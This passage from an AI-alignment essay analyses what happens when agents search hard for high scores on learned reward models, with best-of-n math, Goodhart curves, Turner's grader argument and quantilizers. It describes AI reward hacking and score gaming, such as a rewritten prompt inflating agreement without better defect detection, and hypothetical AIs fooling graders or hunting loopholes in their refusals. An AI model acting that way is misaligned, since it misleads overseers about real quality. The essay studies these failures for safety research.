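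The cosy scenes may also be partly due to a rule the researchers imposed. According to The Posthumanist's opinion piece about the paper, *When Will Enough Be Enough?*, the text had to describe something that could plausibly happen, and without that rule the search produced text that didn't look human at all. If so, the warm sunlight, like the dog faces in feature visualization, is only the best result among those the researchers allowed. But the single-token search had no such rule and still found "LOVE". We can therefore be fairly confident that the best single words make sense, but not that the best paragraphs do.

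The text results give some support to the second step of the original argument, that a model learning from language acquires a rich concept of a person. Scoring love, freedom and children's laughter near the top depends on a good deal of knowledge about people. But the score lacks proportion. The euphoric text piles up pleasant things, as the fooling image of a remote control piled up buttons, and each addition apparently raises the score. Understanding both a cup of tea and a human life doesn't settle how many cups of tea are worth a life. Most people would say no number is, but the choices between ordinary conversations that a model learns from may never include that comparison.

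The images suggest a different weakness. When a model describes static as a woman holding a laughing baby, its concepts of a woman and a baby may be sound, and the fault may lie in how it gets from pixels to concepts. In that case the second step still holds, because it is about the concept, but concern attached to that concept would still respond to static. The image may also raise the preference score in some other way, with the descriptions as a by-product. The first explanation seems more likely because the descriptions are so consistently pleasant, but the evidence doesn't rule out the other.

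### Measuring concern for somebody else

Scoring a word and choosing between experiences are both different from caring. A reward model never has to help anyone, and the models in Ren and colleagues' research were asked about their own happiness.

*Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026) comes closer to measuring concern for others, although here the others are AI systems. It defines welfare regard as considering, for another's own sake, how one's actions might benefit or harm them. The researchers put five models in realistic work settings and recorded what each did when another model seemed to be struggling. They stress that they can measure only *apparent* regard, since a model may help for some other reason.

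Ordinary changes of circumstance already had large effects, even without optimised inputs. In one setting, models designed experiments that put other models in situations where they could not succeed. The designing models added protections, such as a way for the subject to leave, in 3% of cases when the user wanted to measure cheating and in 43% when the user was only curious to watch the subject struggle. Within a single setting, one model's rate of showing regard could differ by as much as 75 percentage points depending on which model needed it.

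A model could also show one form of concern strongly and another rarely. Grok 4.3 was the most willing to give up its own place in a queue so that another agent could work, but it almost never comforted a subagent that had received abusive comments. Claude Opus 4.8 gave comfort most often. Researchers could test care for people directly by keeping a person's situation the same and searching for the description that draws the most concern from a model. The result would depend heavily on which form of concern they scored, since the description that draws the most sympathy might not draw any help.

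## What happens when an agent searches for the highest score

Researchers found the fooling images and superstimuli by deliberately searching for high scores. This doesn't settle whether a capable agent would run a similar search on its own, which people have debated mostly using the example of faces.

### Typical faces and the most face-like image

Grace used faces to answer Yudkowsky's claim that human values are fragile. The post showed eight faces from a website that generates them, with no cherry-picking, and all looked ordinary. Grace had once seen a face made of neon green goo there, but guessed that developers could make such failures very rare. A child who draws a face from memory may leave out the nose, and someone who writes down human values from memory may likewise leave out boredom. Grace suspects that writing values down was closer to the plan when Yudkowsky made the argument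 in 2009. A network that learns from many examples is more likely to get everything slightly wrong than to leave out a part.

Soares replied, "wake me when the allegedly maximally-facelike image looks human".

Several people thought this reply was confused. The website used two networks: a *generator*, which turns a list of random numbers into a picture, and a *discriminator*, which learns to tell those pictures from photographs. One critic took "maximally face-like" to mean the picture that the generator makes from the most probable list of numbers, which is all zeros. The critic tried this with a published generator and got a normal face. Another pointed out that *diffusion models*, which make a picture by removing noise step by step, don't search for a maximum either, however much computing power they have.

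Soares's defenders meant a different image, the one the discriminator would score highest. They expected it to look horrifying, though none of them reported testing this. A critic answered that people don't use face generators to search for the highest score unless they want something horrifying.

The two sides were describing different operations. Let $p(x)$ be how probable an image $x$ is among pictures of faces, and $f(x)$ the score that a learned function gives it as a face. A generator and a maximiser then do these two things:

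$$x \sim p(x) \qquad\text{and}\qquad x^* = \arg\max_x f(x).$$

The generator draws a typical example, and the maximiser finds the example with the highest score. The most probable example differs from both, as one of Soares's defenders showed with essays. The most probable essay, according to a language model, is a single word or, after correcting for length, the same word repeated over and over. Someone who wants a really good essay wants neither the most probable essay nor a typical one.

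Grace's faces are good evidence that a network can learn a complicated concept without missing anything important. But they are no evidence about what a search for the highest score would find, and such searches on ordinary image classifiers have mostly found static.

Many systems fall between ordinary sampling and maximising the score. Training on a reward model, as in the flattery example, favours high-scoring answers more strongly as $\beta$ rises. Setting $\beta$ to zero leaves ordinary sampling unchanged, while a very large $\beta$ comes close to maximising. One of Soares's critics mentioned that diffusion models can also plan sequences of actions, and that raising the equivalent of $\beta$ gives plans that score higher but are less and less realistic. The two sides could therefore agree about what happens at both extremes and still disagree about how strongly a useful AI has to favour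 high scores.

Faces are also an unusually easy case. A person can check a picture of a face by looking at it, but can't check a plan for running a hospital that way. If a generator produces green goo once in a million pictures, someone can delete the picture. The same error rate would be unacceptable in an agent that makes a million decisions about people's lives.

### A score made of true value and error

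A simple model shows when searching harder helps. Suppose an agent scores each option at $u = v + e$, where $v$ is the option's true value and $e$ is an error. Even a large error is harmless if it is the same for every option. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that if every score is a thousand too high, the best option still ranks first. Errors that differ between options cause trouble, because an agent that picks options for their high scores is partly picking them for their large positive errors.

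Let $v$ and $e$ be independent and normally distributed, with means of zero and variances $\sigma_v^2$ and $\sigma_e^2$. The expected true value of an option that scores $u$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[v \mid u] = \frac{\sigma_v^2}{\sigma_v^2+\sigma_e^2}\,u,$$

which is $u/2$ when both variances are 1. An option that scores 6 is worth only 3 on average. That is disappointing, but it is still far better than an ordinary option, so selection helps however far it goes.

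In *best-of-n*, the simplest kind of search, the agent draws $n$ options at random and keeps the one that scores highest. The highest of 100 standard normal numbers averages about 2.51. The score here has a standard deviation of $\sqrt2$, so the highest-scoring of 100 options scores about 3.5 on average and is worth about 1.8.

Researchers measure how far such a search departs from ordinary sampling with the *KL divergence*, which is zero when two distributions are identical. Let $r$ be the share of ordinary options that score lower than the chosen one. For an option picked at random, every value of $r$ between 0 and 1 is equally likely. For the best of $n$, the density of $r$ is $n r^{n-1}$, so the divergence is

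$$\int_0^1 n r^{n-1}\ln\!\big(n r^{n-1}\big)\,dr \;=\; \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

For 100 options this is $4.61 - 0.99$, or about 3.6. The formula doesn't depend on which score the agent uses, and *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) relies on this to compare different reward models under the same pressure. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that the formula gives an upper limit for language models. The actual divergence can be lower because a model may give the same answer twice. If a model always gives the same answer, the divergence is zero for any $n$.

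The result changes completely if large errors are more common. Suppose $e$ has the density $\frac{2}{\pi(1+e^2)^2}$ instead of a normal one. Its mean is still 0 and its variance is still 1, but it has *heavy tails*, meaning that the chance of an error falls slowly as the size of the error grows. This error exceeds 10 about once in 4,800 draws, compared with about once in $10^{23}$ for a normal error.

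| Options searched | Divergence | True value of the winner, normal error | True value of the winner, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.3 | 0.7 |
| 10,000 | 8.2 | 2.7 | 0.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 12.8 | 3.4 | 0.06 |

With ten options, the results are too similar to tell whether the score's errors are normal or heavy-tailed. With a million options and heavy-tailed errors, the winner typically scores around 70, and nearly all of that is error. High scores usually combine value and error when errors are normal, because a value of 3 with an error of 3 is much more common than an error of 6, but a single enormous error is the more likely cause when errors are heavy-tailed.

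*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a similar result for training. Developers often penalise a model for diverging from its original version, hoping to limit the damage from errors in the reward. If the errors are light-tailed, relaxing this penalty lets the best policies reach arbitrarily high true value. If the errors are heavy-tailed, some policies earn arbitrarily high reward but are no more useful than the original model.

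A made-up case shows how the penalty fails. Suppose the chance that an answer's error exceeds $x$ is $1/x^3$, so errors above a million occur once in $10^{18}$ answers. Suppose also that a policy gives such an answer once in every thousand and otherwise behaves like the original model. Its average reward rises by at least 1,000, but its users are no better off. Its divergence is only about 0.03, far less than for the best of ten, because it behaves normally 999 times out of 1,000.

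Kwa and colleagues also measured the tails of existing reward models and found them consistent with light-tailed error. They warn that future sources of reward may differ, since heavy-tailed distributions are common in the real world.

Searching for the highest score can fail even when the tails are light, if the error depends on the kind of option. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) treats best-of-n as a competition between the highest-scoring right answers and the highest-scoring wrong ones. Suppose half of a model's answers are right, and the scores of right and wrong answers are both normally distributed. Right answers average 1 with a standard deviation of 1, while wrong answers average 0 with a standard deviation of 2. Among answers that score above 1, 62% are right. Above 3, only 25% are right, and above 6, about one in 5,000. A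 long enough search therefore almost always ends with a wrong answer, even though right answers score higher on average.

A concept of a person could fail in this way too. Real people might get high, fairly similar scores, while things that aren't people might score low on average but vary widely, because there are so many more kinds of them.

### What happens to real scores

In 2022 Leo Gao and colleagues studied what happens when a search or a training run optimizes heavily for a reward model's score. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* describes the pattern their work made familiar, in which the score keeps rising while true quality improves at first and then gets worse.

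Recent work finds the same curve with other kinds of score. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes training a model on medical questions with a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer. On a separate, harder set of questions, the rubric score and a more trustworthy "gold" score rose together for about 240 steps. The gold score then peaked at 31.2% and averaged 28.2% over the last 200 of the 600 training steps, while the rubric score climbed to 72%. On science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak.

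Collecting more human comparisons delays the decline, but the benefit grows slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) reports an experiment with reward models trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. Each model chose among up to 8,192 answers to a question. The largest true gain from searching grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If that pattern continues, the gain made by going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons could be repeated only by increasing the number to about 1.2 billion.

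Kwa and colleagues found light-tailed errors in reward models. If those errors were also independent of true quality, none of these declines should occur. They do occur, which suggests that the errors aren't independent. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) gives a likely reason. A larger search finds more unusual answers, and the reward model's training data included few of those, so its scores for them depend on accidental correlations.

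A decline isn't inevitable. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* also lists cases in which quality rises throughout, falls from the start, or falls and then recovers. But a developer who sees quality improve over the first hundred options still knows little about the quality of the millionth.

### Whether an agent would search against its own concept

Turner accepts that maximising a learned score goes badly, but argues that a well-designed agent wouldn't do it. The objection applies to any agent that tries to find the plan some *grader* would rate highest, whether the grader is a person, a separate network or part of the agent itself. Turner thinks a capable agent of this kind will find plans that fool the grader, even if the task is as simple as petting dogs or moving a strawberry. If simple goals fail as badly as complicated ones, the problem is probably the agent's design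 rather than the complexity of human values.

Turner illustrates this with a mother who wants her son to take school seriously. She could make him care about working hard or about what she would *rate* as hard work. If he cares about her ratings, he studies her. He notices that she has a crush on the gym teacher and that plans keeping him near the teacher get slightly higher ratings. If he became superintelligent, he might discover that drawing certain runes and tilting his head at 63 degrees makes his model of her give a rating of ten million instead of the usual eight or nine.

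The boy who cares about working hard has no reason to use runes. When his friends start talking about a video game before maths, he walks away because he expects the conversation to distract him in class. He also compares options, but he judges them by what they will lead to.

An agent that cared about people in this way would have no reason to look for static that its own person-detector scored highly, because finding it would help nobody. Turner adds that a reflective agent would avoid search methods it expected to mislead it. Its values also wouldn't have to be exactly right. Someone fanatical about white diamonds and someone fanatical about pink ones would both fill the world with diamonds, but an AI that wanted high *evaluations* of its diamond production might make none.

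Such an agent still has to compare plans, though, and it does so using something it learned. In Turner's own sketch of a diamond-making agent, the agent starts with a plan to do nothing, thinks of five changes at a time, and adopts the first one whose predicted results score higher according to its learned desire for diamonds.

We can use the value-and-error model to test how much this matters. Suppose each change adds a random amount of true value and a random error, both standard normal. On average, an accepted change looks 1.13 better but is only 0.56 better. After 100 accepted changes, the plan looks about 113 better but is only about 56 better. Looking at only a few plans at a time therefore doesn't remove the problem, because the agent can accumulate a lot of error without ever considering an extreme option.

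With the heavy-tailed error from the table, though, each accepted change is still 0.64 better on average. That error left the best of a million options nearly worthless, but it does no special harm here because the agent takes the first improvement it finds rather than the largest. So Turner is right that how an agent searches can matter as much as what it learned. The calculation is optimistic in one way, because it gives every change a new error. If the agent's concept has a consistent flaw, every change can exploit it.

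A critic of Turner focused on flaws of that kind. Suppose developers sometimes reward the agent while it is thinking "this will make pretty, transparent rocks". The agent makes diamonds during training and later covers the universe in clear quartz. The agent values transparent rocks, so it isn't fooling itself when it judges the quartz an excellent idea, even though a developer would call the quartz an extreme input to a badly learned concept.

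One of Turner's supporters replied that a grader at least doubles the work. Developers have to make the agent aim at the grader and make the grader impossible to fool, whereas an agent with its own values only needs the right values. The critic doubted that the number of problems matters much, since one big problem can be worse than two small ones.

Turner's argument seems to work against self-deception, but not when the agent's concept of a person is wrong. An agent that cares about people and understands that its detector can be fooled has a motive to check. It could compare the detector's output with everything else it knows about people, such as that they eat, age and answer questions. But if its concept of a person includes something we wouldn't count as one, the agent will still count that thing as a person after every check that relies on the concept.

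### Valuing an appearance and valuing a state of the world

Valuing an *appearance* means wanting to perceive something, whereas valuing a *state of the world* means wanting it to be true. An agent that valued the appearance of healthy people could get what it wanted by taping a photograph of them over its camera. An agent that valued their health would have no reason to do this, because it would predict that the people behind the photograph were still ill. Similarly, most parents would refuse a drug that made them believe their sick daughter had recovered.

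Human misfires are of both sorts.

| Misfire | What the care responds to |
|---|---|
| Owners dote on AIBO while knowing that it is a machine | An appearance |
| A gull prefers a giant egg to its own | An appearance, as far as anyone can tell |
| Someone avoids thinking about a friend's suffering because it is unpleasant | Their own feeling, which works like an appearance |
| Blake Lemoine tries to help LaMDA | A state of the world, about which he was probably mistaken |
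| A gosling follows a farmer | A state of the world, namely being near this individual, but the wrong individual |
| Propaganda reduces someone's sympathy for a group | A state of the world, to which they now give too little weight |

The robot dog and the static images that language models preferred to news of a cure for cancer both belong with the appearances. Molecular smiley-faces could belong to either group, depending on the machine's goal. A picture would be enough for a machine whose goal was to see smiles, but a machine whose goal was for smiles to exist, and which counted tiny ones, would have to build them.

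Training can push a model towards looking good, because a grader can reward only what it detects. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* mentions an automated search that rewrote the instructions of a model whose job was to identify defects. One rewrite copied the vocabulary of the reference explanations, which raised the agreement between them and the model's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the model became no more precise at identifying defects.

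An AI that values states of the world would not be satisfied by a photograph placed over its camera, but it still has to recognise which states it wants. A search through possible worlds also has extremes, such as the universe of quartz. If the AI cares about people, the extremes could be beings that fit its idea of a flourishing person better than any human does. These would be harder to detect than static, because they would really exist and might have a reasonable claim to be people.

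### Limiting the search

If the danger lies in the highest-scoring options, an AI could stop searching before it reaches them. Carlsmith's comparison with image models rests on this idea. These models are reliable enough for real use even though adversarial examples fool them. A model that sorts cat pictures has to correctly label enough of the pictures it actually receives, and people disagree about some of those anyway. Carlsmith thinks an AI with somewhat alien motives could similarly be safe if it behaved well on the dangerous inputs it actually received.

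This works best for motives that apply to actions, such as a refusal to seize power, because an AI with such a motive doesn't have to maximize anything. Carlsmith admits that if the AI also has long-term goals, it may look for the nearest plan that its refusals don't quite cover, and that this search brings back the extreme inputs.

Grace doubts that useful AI has to maximise anything. No physical system can compare every possible plan, so all real agents fall somewhere on a scale that begins with the thermostat. A machine made of a huge number of simple reflexes could tidy a house reliably without ever looking for strange new ways to do it. Grace notes that employers often prefer staff who follow rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways. But there is also pressure towards maximising, as developers already train language models hard against learned scores because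 this makes the models more capable, at least for a while.

A *quantilizer* sets a definite limit on the search. It takes an ordinary source of plans, such as what a competent person might do, and picks at random from the top fraction $q$ by score. With $q = 0.01$, the chosen plan is worth about 1.9 on average in the normal version of the model above and about 1.2 in the heavy-tailed version.

A quantilizer's main attraction is its guarantee that, however bad the score is, no plan becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was before selection. If one ordinary plan in a million would be a catastrophe, a quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ chooses a catastrophe at most once in 10,000 decisions on average. Best-of-100 has the same guarantee, because a catastrophic plan can't win unless it is among the 100 the agent draws, but a search through every possible plan has no such limit.

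Researchers have proposed several ways to decide when a search should stop. *From Curiosity to Caution* recommends pessimism about unusual answers. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* derives a warning sign that needs only the scores, which is useful because nobody has a gold score for whether an AI cares about people. But it is designed for problems where the scores of right and wrong answers form two separate groups, which may not be true of plans. *Whether or Where?* (2026) surveys methods including Best-of-Tails, which estimates the shape of the score's tail and uses it to choose between bolder and more cautious selection.

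The guarantee weakens as decisions add up. A system that made 10,000 independent decisions, each with a one in 10,000 risk of catastrophe, would have a 63% chance of at least one catastrophe. A smaller search reduces the risk per decision but also reduces the benefit.

Turner asks where the ordinary source of plans would come from, and whether most plans in its top fraction would really work. For a household robot, records of what people do at home might be good enough. The question is much harder for a disease nobody has cured, because a collection of things people have already tried may not contain a cure. One of Soares's defenders similarly argued that most good futures would look strange to us now, so an AI that stayed close to what is typical would avoid them.
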